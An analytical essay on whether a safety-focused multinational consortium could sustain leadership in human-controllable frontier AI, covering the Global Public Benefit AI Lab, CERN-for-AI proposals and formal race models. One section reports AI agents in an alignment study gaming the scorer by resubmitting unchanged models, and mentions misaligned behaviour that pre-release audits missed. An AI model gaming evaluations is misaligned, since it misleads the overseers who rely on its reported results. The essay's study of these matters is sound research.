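# Whether a safety-focused consortium can sustain leadership in human-controllable AI

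## The proposed consortium and what it would have to achieve

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A small number of companies, most of them in the United States and China, compete to build these systems. Since the late 2010s, researchers, campaigners and some politicians have proposed a consortium lab, which several states, companies or both would own or govern together, and which would develop AI alongside research to make it safe. Some proposals would also have the lab stay at or near the frontier. It is unclear whether the lab could do this, because it would have to keep pace with developers that spend less money, time and computing power on safety.

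Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes building systems that act as intended in unfamiliar circumstances as a hard problem that may become harder. Human-controllable AI is AI that stays within the scope people authorise and that people can inspect, correct and stop. Alignment and control overlap, but a system can have one without the other. A well-aligned system might run in so many places that nobody could shut it down, while strong enough safeguards might contain a badly aligned one.

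Compute is the processing power used to train and run AI systems, measured in operations or processor-hours. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) assumes that growth in compute will continue to drive much of the progress in AI, as it has for at least a decade. If so, no laboratory can be at the frontier without a great deal of it. A lead is the gap between the most advanced developer and the next, measured in capability or in months. If a developer's closest rival needs six months to match its present system, the developer has a six-month lead, whatever the gap in test scores.

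### The Global Public Benefit AI Lab

The most direct statement of the strategy comes from the Trustless Computing Association, a small Geneva non-profit that launched a campaign called the Harnessing AI Risk Initiative in March 2023. The Initiative's spring 2024 prospectus, *Global Public Benefit AI Lab*, describes a public-private consortium of states and AI companies that would try to gain and keep "global leadership or co-leadership" in alignment research, safety measures and the capabilities of AI that people can control. The Initiative put the initial cost at $15 billion or more.

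Membership would be open to all states and companies on equal terms, whatever a state's form of government. The participating states would manage the consortium democratically, and private investors would hold non-voting shares. Companies would supply staff and intellectual property in return for a share of the revenue, which advance purchase agreements with member states would secure. They would also have permanent access to the Lab's models and infrastructure and could use them to build and sell their own products, within safety limits. The first seven states and the first seven companies would temporarily receive extra economic benefits and decision-making rights.

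The Lab would be one of three agencies in a new intergovernmental organisation. An AI Safety Agency would set and enforce safety standards worldwide, and an IT Security Agency would certify the computer systems that the organisation relies on for its own decisions and controls. The organisation is modelled on the Baruch Plan of 1946, in which the United States proposed to the United Nations that an international authority take over the development of atomic weapons and energy. The Soviet Union made a rival proposal and the two sides never agreed.

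According to the Trustless Computing Association's *Harnessing AI Risk Initiative*, a fact sheet from autumn 2024, smaller states would join early for the economic advantage the Lab offered, and the Lab would begin work before the United States or China took part. The ban on unsafe AI can only be effective once both countries accept it, so for its first years the Lab would have to compete with American and Chinese companies that no agency restrained.

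In those years, the consortium would rely for protection on what Rufo Guerreschi, the Association's founder, calls "mutual dependency" (*Building a democratic global governance of AI through a public-private consortium*, 2024). He took the idea from a former chief executive of ASML, the Dutch company that leads the world in the machines that print advanced chips. Most countries cannot become fully independent in chips, but a group of states that included the Netherlands, Germany, Taiwan or South Korea would host companies that the superpowers cannot easily replace, and could use that to bargain for chips. The argument is reasonable, but it depends entirely on which states join.

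No state is on record as having joined. By the spring of 2024 the Initiative had consulted the Geneva missions of four African and South American states, whose sovereign wealth funds together held $130 billion. It also reported a letter of interest from the ambassador of a large regional organisation, preliminary interest from two members of the European Union, and discussions with three of the five leading AI companies. It named none of them. In the autumn the Trustless Computing Association set a target of three to seven states by December 2024 and at least 15 by November 2025. It described the company talks as "highly preliminary", and two full-time volunteers were doing the work.

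The campaign changed direction in September 2024, when the Association moved its activity into a new body, the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI. The Coalition's later appeals concentrate on a treaty between the United States and China. It reports raising $70,000 in total, including $60,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund in February 2025, and describes its work as persuading the dozen or so people who could influence President Trump. Guerreschi calls it a seed-stage coalition of ten non-governmental organisations. *Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI*, an undated appeal on the funding platform Manifund that still listed the Lab beside its two sister agencies, raised nothing. The Lab is best read as a prospectus that offers no evidence on whether the strategy works but is unusually explicit about what the strategy would have to deliver.

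### What "leadership" could mean

The phrase "leadership or co-leadership" covers at least three different achievements, and a consortium could manage one of them while failing at the others.

Capability leadership means having the most capable system in the world. It is the easiest kind of leadership to recognise, though it is also the most expensive to maintain. The Harnessing AI Risk Initiative clearly wanted this kind, since it hoped the Lab's technology would "far outcompete all others in capabilities and safety".

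Control leadership means having a system that is somewhat less capable than the best, but that people can inspect, correct and stop more reliably than any similarly capable system. "Co-leadership" in human-controllable AI could reasonably mean this. The system would still have to be close to the frontier, because a method that controls a weak model may fail on a strong one.

Influence means shaping how other developers build AI. A laboratory could do this by developing safety methods that others copy, creating tests that regulators adopt, or setting conditions on access to its models. It might never train a frontier model. Whether such influence counts as leadership is debatable, but several of the best-known proposals aim only for this.

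### The family of proposals

Most proposals similar to the Lab are called "CERN for AI", after the European physics laboratory founded in 1954 and funded jointly by 23 member states. The organisers of a debate at the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP) trace the phrase to a 2017 summit in Geneva, where the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus proposed the idea. They also note that nobody has settled whether the institution should train frontier models, build socially useful applications or do basic and safety research, or whether it should be one site, a network or a fund. The Simon Institute, a Geneva think tank, has catalogued 14 prominent proposals and three existing projects under the label. They include a safety institute that tests other developers' models, a programme to keep Europe competitive in compute, and a joint effort to build frontier systems.

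Writers on a CERN for AI agree on neither its form nor its purpose. RAND's *Assessing the Value of a CERN-Like Multinational Research Organization for AI* (2025) reviews the history of CERN and separates five concepts of what a CERN for AI might be. It proposes comparing them with Porter's five forces to find out which might deliver the most value and what obstacles each would meet. Porter's five forces is a standard business strategy tool that rates an organisation's position by the rivalry it faces, the threat of new entrants, the threat of substitutes, and the bargaining power of its suppliers and buyers.

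This business tool suits a public laboratory like the Global Public Benefit AI Lab because the Lab would earn its income in a market. Most of the forces would work against it. Its suppliers are powerful, since *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* counts only one to three companies at many steps of the AI supply chain. Its rivals are already established. Substitutes are also plentiful, as Ho and colleagues report that models at the frontier a year earlier were already widely available in 2023. High costs keep out new entrants, which would hurt the Lab until it was established and help it afterwards. Only the buyers are favourable, because member states would commit to purchases in advance. CERN never faced comparable competition, since no commercial rival was building a larger accelerator every year.

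The proposed institutions fall roughly into those that would build frontier models and those that would study or distribute them. In the first group, the Future of Life Institute (2024) describes a CERN for AI that would centralise frontier training runs in one facility. A separate monitoring agency would enforce this by controlling chip imports, so that only countries verifiably committed to safe practice could accumulate large amounts of compute. A proposed Multinational AGI Consortium has a similar design, and either laboratory would lead because others would not be allowed to compete.

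Other proposed builders would have to gain a leading position. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) argues that a partnership of "AI bridge powers", middle-ranking states with AI capacity of their own, can feasibly produce frontier models and needs to do so to protect its sovereignty and prosperity. Other proposals include a US-led partnership of allied states and companies, and a European blueprint from the Centre for Future Generations modelled on the American ARPA research agencies. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Brundage makes the general case for pooling. He compares AI development today to a world where each building is put up by one person, because law or distrust keeps builders apart, even though a group could make a better and safer one. He is not certain that this is the right overall plan.

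Two of the ideas behind the Lab appear in the paper by Ho and colleagues at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and several universities. One is a Frontier AI Collaborative, an international public-private partnership that would acquire or develop advanced AI and distribute it. The precedents are Gavi, which buys vaccines for poor countries, and the nuclear fuel bank of the International Atomic Energy Agency. The Collaborative could contract with existing developers for access to their models instead of training its own. It would serve societies that commercial developers neglect. More speculatively, it could offer its technology as a reward to states that accept strict regulation, and use its models for protective work such as repairing security flaws in critical infrastructure.

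Guerreschi presents the paper as a call for such a Collaborative, but it is much more cautious than that. It expresses doubt that access alone would do much for poor countries, and it describes a conflict at the centre of the design. The Collaborative is meant to spread access, yet a system strong enough to protect the world against dangerous AI would itself be dangerous if it spread. The paper concludes that the Collaborative's viability as a home for legitimately controlled technology is unclear.

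The other idea is an AI Safety Project patterned on CERN, with large amounts of compute, engineers and leading researchers, which would work on the reliability of models that companies supplied by agreement. The argument for it is that safety is a public good, which private companies tend to underfund. Ho and colleagues raise two difficulties. Companies may refuse access to their models because a researcher with enough access could copy them. The Project may also draw safety researchers away from frontier labs, where they can learn the most. To reduce these problems, researchers could hold joint appointments. Tests of a model's behaviour often need only the access that ordinary customers have, and research into a model's inner workings may not need the latest model.

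Chatham House, the London policy institute, reached a similar view in 2024. It added that a safety institute would be unlikely to control the most capable systems itself, so it would learn about new problems late and from the companies it was supposed to check. It might therefore struggle to keep good researchers. Marcus still favoured a CERN for AI safety.

| Source | What the body would do | Would it train frontier models? | Kind of leadership |
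|---|---|---|---|
| Harnessing AI Risk Initiative | Build and license AI beside two regulatory agencies | Yes | Capability and control |
| Future of Life Institute | Hold frontier training runs in one facility | Yes, without competitors | Capability, by monopoly |
| *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* | Produce frontier models for a group of states | Yes | Capability |
| Ho and colleagues, Frontier AI Collaborative | Acquire or develop AI and distribute access | Possibly | Influence through access |
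| Ho and colleagues, AI Safety Project | Study models that companies supply | No | Influence through research |
| Chatham House | Coordinate international safety research | No | Influence through research |

### The conditions for success

A consortium that takes the Lab's aim literally must reach the frontier, stay there, fund safety work, keep its mission, and avoid being overtaken by less careful rivals. One that seeks only influence need not be at the frontier, but it then depends on other developers for access.

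To reach the frontier, the consortium would have to catch up with companies that have a long head start. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* describes this as feasible for its group of states but also estimates that the United States controls about 75% of the world's AI compute. The Lab's shortcut was to recruit leading companies as partners, but they would have to share their most valuable property with a consortium that intends to outcompete everyone.

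Staying at the frontier is a separate problem from reaching it, because the frontier moves. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the compute cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. If a consortium spent heavily to match the best system of one year, many others could soon do the same for a fraction of the price, so a single large endowment would keep it at the frontier only for a while.

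The safety cost is the capability, compute, money or time that a developer gives up to make a system safer. Suppose a consortium reserves a fifth of its compute for safety work that does nothing for capability, while a rival reserves none. To stay level, all else being equal, the consortium needs 125 units of compute for every 100 the rival has. It would need less if some of the safety work also made its systems more useful, and how often that happens is one of the main disagreements about the strategy.

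The consortium could abandon its mission even if it had enough money. The Harnessing AI Risk Initiative promised partner companies terms designed to raise their market value, which gives them a reason to resist any costly delay. More seriously, it left open the possibility of member states deciding to relax the Lab's requirements on loss of control, or even to release a superintelligence (an AI that surpasses people at all tasks) deliberately, if alignment research advanced far enough or if others seemed likely to release a more dangerous one. The Lab would then give up its founding aim of keeping AI under human control because of the pressure it was meant to withstand.

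Rivals can also defeat the strategy by building unsafe systems of their own. The harm from a badly controlled system crosses borders, so a safe model in one laboratory gives limited protection against an unsafe one elsewhere. A competitor that skips the safety work may also reach the same capabilities first. The Future of Life Institute would remove such competitors by withholding chips from states that refuse verification. The Lab would rely on its bargaining position in the supply chain and on a ban that the United States and China had yet to accept.

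## Why a safety-focused developer would build frontier AI at all

A safety-focused developer that builds frontier AI advances a technology it considers dangerous. It usually argues that others will build powerful AI anyway. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, calls its position "a calculated bet" in a passage quoted by Lawfare, and prefers having safety-focused labs at the frontier to leaving it to less careful developers. The bet combines several arguments: a developer at the frontier can study the most capable models, influence how others build AI, and draw customers and staff away from careless rivals. A public body may also be free to choose research that companies neglect. These arguments need different evidence, and not all of them require the developer to be ahead of every rival.

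### Access to capable models

The access argument assumes that safety research advances mainly when AI itself advances. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) gives two reasons for this assumption, although it opposes the policy that others base on them. Researchers often cannot tell whether a result from a weak model will hold in a stronger one, so they need strong models to study. Strong models can also do some of the research. Models already help develop their successors, and *Automated Alignment Researchers* (Anthropic, 2026) examines whether they could give alignment researchers the same help. If they cannot, alignment may fall behind.

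The best evidence comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), in which AI agents tried to correct ten alignment failures. These included deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief), compliance with jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's refusals) and reward hacking (exploiting a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants). Two of the three researchers are affiliated with Anthropic, and the agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8.

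Five agents worked in parallel on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier methods, chose one to try, described it in writing before seeing any result, and trained a small model for about 30 minutes on a single Nvidia H200 processor. A separate program then scored the trained model on three to five benchmarks, or standard tests, whose questions the agents never saw. The score for each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

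share closed = (score after training − score before) ÷ (perfect score − score before)

A model that rises from 40% to 70% on a test has closed half the gap to 100%. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares across the tests. That mean is zero if any share is zero, so a method could not succeed by ignoring one of the tests. Chen and colleagues disqualified methods that clearly lowered a model's scores in mathematics, college-level knowledge or following instructions. They also barred the agents from training a model on a stronger model's answers.

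For all ten failures, the leading method beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had not worked on. The gains mostly held in Petri, an open-source tool that simulates long conversations to provoke bad behaviour, and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety had up to eight hours each and supplied 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap, while the human researchers closed 20%. An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher. Agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction.

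The comparison was uneven, and Chen and colleagues do not treat it as direct. The researchers could not test and revise their ideas, whereas the agents' result is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, which biases it upwards. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero, so the agents had little to beat. Researchers at frontier companies might also have done better with more time and stronger incentives. A safer conclusion is that agents can cheaply produce many promising methods for people to choose from and refine. The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, usually by resubmitting an unchanged model to try to get a higher score by chance, but none of these attempts became a reported result.

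Most of this research did not require a frontier laboratory. The agents ran on a model that Anthropic has released, and the models they repaired were open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run their trained parameters. Most had two to four billion parameters, and the largest had seven billion. Further runs on open-weight models of 32 and 72 billion parameters also reduced the failures. A university or a consortium could have done the same work by renting the agents. Outsiders can also retrain open-weight models and edit their internal workings, which customers of a closed model usually cannot do.

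One experiment did need a frontier developer, since nobody could have run it without Anthropic's permission. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 write training data for an early, unreleased version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. In about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet 5 raised the early version's alignment score in Petri to 65%. The released version, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. This was the closest the study came to having one AI system align a stronger successor. But the experiment measured only the same ten failures, and the early version had already received some training relevant to alignment.

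The access argument is stronger for failures that nobody has yet described. Agents can improve only what a benchmark measures, and Chen and colleagues point out that some failures have no benchmark. A failure may first appear in the most advanced models, or it may have seemed too minor in earlier ones for anyone to build a test. A developer with full access may still miss such failures. After cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment that severe. It has since added tests for the behaviour, including a hacking exercise with no permitted solution.

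The main objection concerns research that benchmarks cannot score. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) argues that much alignment research consists of vaguely defined tasks whose results are hard to check. An automated programme could therefore produce convincing work with serious errors that neither people nor agents notice, leading its developer to trust a misaligned system. The August study avoided this problem by choosing failures that existing tests could measure.

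### Influence on other developers and on law

The influence argument assumes that other companies, buyers and legislators pay attention to what a leading developer does. The strongest example is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, which required stricter safeguards as models became more capable. In a review of the policy, Anthropic (2026) reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months. California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require frontier developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk. These events are consistent with influence, but Anthropic is assessing its own influence, and the others may have acted for other reasons.

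Anthropic had less success using the policy to persuade others that AI was dangerous. It had hoped that once a model crossed a threshold, such as the ability to help make biological weapons, the evidence would move other companies and governments to act. But its tests could not settle whether a model had crossed one. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. Passing them does not show that the risk is high, though, and laboratory trials take so long that stronger models are available before they finish. Meanwhile, the American government has prioritized competitiveness.

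A leading developer's influence can also lower standards, since companies that copy its policies may follow when it weakens them. In February 2026, Anthropic separated the measures it would take alone from the more ambitious ones it recommends to the whole industry. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI welcomed the honesty of the change but feared that other companies would use it as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

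### Drawing users, staff and money from rivals

The displacement argument depends on customers, researchers and investment being limited, so that a careful developer gains them at the expense of careless ones. There is little evidence for this argument. The Centre for Future Generations' *Frontier AI initiative* cites a Deloitte figure of 26% to support its claim that trustworthy systems have higher adoption rates. But higher adoption could enlarge the market without taking anything from rivals.

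A careful developer can, however, lose business because a less restrictive supplier is available. In the clearest case, the US Defense Department cut its use of Claude and labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, and within hours OpenAI announced a deal to provide models for classified networks. This account comes from Atlas Daily, a news summary that partly credits Axios, and it covers only one customer, which may not represent the wider market.

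Competition for staff could also backfire. Ho and colleagues' worry about drawing safety researchers away from frontier labs applies here too, because the people most willing to join a safety-focused lab are probably those who were making their previous employers more careful.

### Research without pressure to release

The public-purpose argument starts from companies' need to sell products and satisfy investors. In its *Response to the call for evidence on a European strategy for AI*, the Centre for Future Generations estimates that the AI industry spends about 2% of its research and development budget on safety, against 50–90% in other industries. The Centre advocates a European laboratory, and its comparison depends heavily on what counts as safety research. It also says leading companies neglect subjects such as making AI systems report their beliefs and reasoning accurately, and limiting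 the risks when AI systems interact. It argues that a non-profit could pursue such work without the pressure to "release or perish".

Seven European countries have now adopted part of this reasoning. On 2 December 2026, France, the Netherlands, Germany, Italy, Finland, Luxembourg and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI). *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI*, published by Libnanews, reports that the initiative's non-profit laboratory is meant to support work that is too large for a university team and too far from the market for many investors. Its named subjects are models of the physical world, learning methods, simulation and tools for science. The laboratory's management has yet to choose the first programmes, which may include safety, but the freedom to do neglected research does not guarantee that they will.

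Public bodies also face pressures. President Macron said "We want to win this race" at the close of a Paris conference, as Hürriyet Daily News reported in *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* (2026). Private investors who pledged €150 billion to European AI made the money explicitly conditional on policy, according to *Private Investors are Steering Europe's AI Race* (Warso, 2026). Even the Centre for Future Generations, which wants a laboratory sheltered from competition, urges Europe to hurry because the cost of developing a frontier model grows 3.5-fold each year.

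In *Why should leading AI labs join an open coalition of states*, Guerreschi similarly argues that companies acting alone cannot reconcile their safety missions with competition, and that a joint laboratory, the Global Public Benefit AI Lab, would relieve them of pressure to sacrifice safety. Yet the Lab would also have to sustain global leadership and earn revenue from licences sold in advance, and customers who have paid for a leading system are likely to want it on time.

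### The case against racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum direct their argument at states that race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as the most competent humans in every cognitive field. They define racing as acting mainly to speed up one's own development and reach AGI before others. By that definition, a consortium that stayed near the frontier without putting speed first would not be racing, but one that aimed to "far outcompete all others", as the Harnessing AI Risk Initiative hoped to do, probably would be.

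The view that they attack rests on four assumptions:

- AGI is technically feasible soon.
- An actor that controls AGI while its competitors do not gains a decisive strategic advantage, enough to dominate everyone else.
- A nation's security and prosperity depend on who gains that advantage.
- Some other actor is racing already or is likely to.

Supporters often add the access argument. If alignment research depends on frontier models, slowing down delays safety research too and gains little.

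Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum at first grant all four assumptions and argue that racing is still too dangerous. Solving alignment would remove only the risk that misaligned AI takes over. People could still misuse AGI, start a war to stop a rival from obtaining it, or gradually hand over power to AI systems. Rapid disruption could also break down social institutions. Laws, treaties and institutions might reduce these risks, but they take time.

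They also use the access argument against racing. If a race doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study and use each generation of models before a stronger one replaces it. Much safety research consists of tests that show when a system has become too capable for its developer to handle safely, and these tests are of little use to a developer under too much competitive pressure to stop. This seems to me the most damaging point for a safety-focused developer, because testing is much of what it hopes to do at the frontier.

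They then question the assumption about decisive advantage. A single step in capability may not be enough to dominate, so a winner might need to be many steps ahead, and rivals could prevent that by theft, copying or sabotage. Finally, they deny that any actor is certain to race, and argue that racing persuades others to race. In 2025 they did not think a race to AGI had begun, because governments invested relatively little in frontier AI and talent still moved between countries. Judging by Macron's words, that view is harder to defend now.

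The table summarises the argument as payoffs for two actors. Each row changes one number, and higher numbers are better for the actor.

| Stage of the argument | Neither races | It races alone | Only its rival races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case for racing | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Adding the risks of a race | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Doubting decisive advantage | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Adding the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

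The top row is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each actor does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither raced. The bottom row is a stag hunt, in which holding back is the best choice if the other actor also holds back. In the stag hunt, an actor that believes its rival will hold back with probability p expects 5p from holding back and 3p + (1 − p) from racing, so it should hold back if p is above one third. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum intend only the order of the payoffs to matter, so the exact threshold means little.

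In the third row, racing is still at least as good as holding back, whatever the rival does. Restraint becomes attractive only with the last change, which assumes that agreements can bring large benefits. In every row, an actor does better by racing if its rival is certain to race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on that case, but they consider such certainty unrealistic and note that human extinction might be worse than a rival's victory.

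Supporters of safety-focused laboratories reply that if these laboratories don't build frontier AI, others still will. Anthropic gives this reason in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) for not promising to pause alone. It argues that if one developer stopped while others continued without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the responsible one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this situation has not yet arisen.

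The reply is persuasive if rivals will continue regardless. But any developer that considers itself more careful than its rivals can use it, and if they all do, they create the race that each gives as its reason for continuing. The reply is also weaker for a newcomer. If Anthropic left, the frontier would have one fewer safety-focused developer, whereas a consortium that never entered would leave the frontier as it is, with companies that already claim the same purpose.

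### Methods that spread and reputations that excuse speed

A careful developer may unintentionally speed up its rivals. They can steal its models, hire its staff, read its papers or train their systems on its models' answers (distillation). Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that AI companies generally reach level two or three on a five-level security scale, while only level five can stop the best-resourced state attackers.

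Safety methods are often meant to spread. About 74% of the methods in the August study used the model's own outputs, so other developers could apply them without a stronger model to imitate. But the same advance may improve both safety and capability. A system that raises safety scores by trial and error could probably raise other scores too, and a model that follows instructions more reliably is also easier to sell.

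A consortium would have to decide what to publish. EFAI says it aims to practise open science and also expects to found companies, but Libnanews reports that its launch statement set no licences for results, models or parameters. The Centre for Future Generations wants sensitive research kept in-house and warns that valuable work on reliability would attract spies. Secrecy would protect the laboratory's position but weaken its influence, because other developers cannot adopt a method they have not seen.

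A reputation for safety may also make rapid development easier to excuse. *The Code Is Not the Law* (Klaassen and Schroeder, 2026) makes a related criticism of Anthropic's constitution for Claude, arguing that its language of constitutions and virtue may obscure who has the power to shape the system and who is accountable for it. This does not show that any developer has moved faster because people trusted it. The danger could still be greater for a consortium, because it would have a public mandate before it had proved itself, and the governments that regulated it might also own it.

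### Which arguments need first place

The public-purpose argument depends least on building frontier AI. Researchers can study many neglected problems with rented or open-weight models, and a laboratory that had to stay in the lead would again face pressure to release its models.

Studying the safety problems of advanced AI usually requires access to a model near the frontier. A consortium could build one or get access through an agreement with a company. Having the leading model would also let it study problems that appear only in that model, until another developer has a comparable one.

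A developer can influence others only if it has enough standing for them to pay attention. Anthropic's policy was the first of its kind, which is different from having the strongest model. A developer that wants to warn the world about a new danger must encounter it before others do, but Anthropic has had the least influence through such warnings.

Displacement is the most demanding, because most buyers will have little reason to prefer a careful developer's product if a rival's is clearly better. A slightly weaker system might still win in manufacturing or pharmaceuticals, where the Centre for Future Generations expects reliability to matter more.

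A consortium could therefore accept second or third place and keep most of the benefits, while giving its rivals less reason to hurry. But it would give up time ahead of its rivals that it could have used for safety work.

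## How a lead can be spent on safety, and how fast it disappears

A developer that is ahead of its rivals can use the time to test and correct its systems. How much this improves safety depends on the size of the lead and on how badly the other developers want to win. A mathematical model from 2013 shows how these two factors combine. Measurements of AI systems suggest that recent leads have mostly lasted weeks or a few months, which would leave a consortium little time for safety work.

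### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

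A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if another team wins safely, and 0 if any team causes a disaster. The number e is enmity, or how much a team loses when another team wins safely instead. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins safely, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that all the teams know each other's capabilities, and that the leader is ahead of the second team by D. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can overtake it only by cutting its own safety below s − D. It would then win, but with an expected payoff of no more than s − D. If it lets the leader win, it expects s(1 − e). It therefore has no reason to overtake as long as

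s(1 − e) ≥ s − D, or more simply s ≤ D/e.

Armstrong and colleagues find that the leader chooses a safety level of D/e, capped at 1, because it wants as much safety as it can have without losing the race.

For example, suppose e is 0.5 and two teams have capabilities of 0.9 and 0.6. The lead of 0.3 allows the leader a safety level of 0.6, so the chance of disaster is 40%. The second team could win by cutting its safety to just under 0.3, but it would gain nothing, because its expected payoff is already 0.3 if the leader wins. To be completely safe, the leader would need a lead of at least 0.5.

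### Adding a consortium

Now suppose a consortium enters with a capability of 0.8. The lead falls to 0.1, the leader's safety falls to 0.2, and the chance of disaster doubles to 80%. The consortium raises the risk even though it doesn't win, because the leader has to give up precautions to stay ahead of it.

The effect depends on the consortium's capability when it enters. At 0.6 or below, its entry changes nothing. At exactly 0.9, it ties with the leader, and neither can take any safety precautions without falling behind. It would need a capability of 1.2 to win with the original leader's safety level of 0.6. "Co-leadership", which the Harnessing AI Risk Initiative would accept for its Lab, is therefore the most dangerous position in the model.

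The consortium could instead merge with the leader. If the merged team is no stronger than the original leader, its capability is 0.9, its nearest rival is again at 0.6, and safety returns to 0.6.

Another remedy is to make losing less painful. If the teams share the benefits of AI so that enmity falls to 0.25, a lead of 0.1 allows a safety level of 0.4 instead of 0.2. This calculation leaves out what the winner gives up by sharing. Suppose the winner gives each of the two losing teams a tenth of the value of its victory. It keeps 0.8 and the others get 0.6 each, a ratio that corresponds to an enmity of 0.25. The leader's expected payoff still rises from 0.2 to 0.32, because the race is so much safer.

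*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) uses the same model to study a windfall clause, a promise by AI companies to share extremely large profits. It calculates what each of n evenly matched teams can expect before anyone knows who will win. The formula simplifies to

expected payoff = expected safety × (1 − e(n − 1)/n).

Lower enmity raises both factors in this product, so before the race is decided, every team has a reason to agree to share, though the winner may reconsider afterwards.

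These examples treat the consortium like any other team, since all teams in the model have the same preferences. If the consortium instead insisted on total safety, a capability of 0.8 would give it a score of −0.2, below the leader's 0.3. It would have no chance of winning, but it also wouldn't push the leader to reduce safety. A consortium can put pressure on the leader only if it is willing to compromise on safety itself.

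### The number of teams and what they know

Armstrong and colleagues also calculate the risk before the teams' capabilities are set. Each team's capability is drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. When μ is large, capability matters much more than skipping safety precautions, and the risk is low. Every team abandons its precautions when μ is close to 0.

The model has three cases, which differ in what teams know about capability. If no team knows any team's capability, all teams choose the same safety level, s. A small cut in safety raises a team's chance of winning by 1/μ times the size of the cut, and winning instead of losing is worth se. The cut also makes the team's own victory more dangerous, and the team has a 1/n chance of winning. These effects balance at s = μ/(en). If each team knows only its own capability, c, it chooses a safety level of c/(en − e + 1). If every team knows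 all capabilities, the leader chooses D/e as before. Safety is capped at 1 in all three cases.

The table shows the probability of disaster that follows from these formulas when μ is 1.

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | All teams know all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 33% | 63% | 53% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0% | 50% | 32% |

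More teams usually mean more risk, except when teams know only their own capability and μ is large. Only weak teams take risks then, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

Information also makes the race more dangerous. The race is safest when teams know neither their own position nor their rivals', because no team can then see that a close rival is about to overtake it. Whether it is better for teams to know every team's position or only their own depends on enmity and on μ. AI companies are closest to the last column, since they now publish test results for most models they release. Armstrong and colleagues admit that secrecy could make it harder for teams to trust each other and reach agreements, an effect their model leaves out.

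### What the model leaves out

The model assumes a single race that has one winner and takes no time. Teams cannot respond to a rival's behaviour or reward its restraint. The losers' systems never harm anyone, although in reality an unsafe system from a company in second place could. The model also assumes that added safety always reduces speed at the same rate, whereas some safety work also makes a system more useful. Its quantities have no units, so a lead of 0.3 cannot be translated into months.

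*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models AI development over time. It starts from a proposal by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to slow AI development so that safety research and institutions can catch up. In its model, two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed), and each firm's capability is the sum of its past speeds. The danger depends on how far the more capable firm is above a safety threshold, which rises over time.

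If the danger is low enough and the firms care little enough about the future, they always race. At intermediate levels of danger, the firms may both race or both hold back, depending on what each expects the other to do. Holding back is easier to sustain when safety research advances faster, when the danger is greater, and when firms care more about the future.

This is more hopeful than the 2013 model, in which a small lead means little safety unless enmity is low. But it also implies that a laboratory may not be able to end the race by doing better safety research. At least when danger rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium even if safety research advances almost as fast as AI possibly can, so the firms still need some reason to expect restraint from each other.

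Information also has a different effect over a longer period. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises work by Fudenberg and Koh on the same two-firm problem, which found that hidden capabilities make mutual restraint harder to sustain. In a single race, not knowing a rival's capabilities stops a firm from reacting when the rival is close, but over a longer period it also stops the firm from checking that the rival is holding back. A consortium that hopes to negotiate with its competitors should probably give more weight to the second effect. The same paper cites a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which splitting the industry's resources among more developers leads them to put more weight on speed. This supports the older warning about new entrants, particularly if a consortium hires from existing companies.

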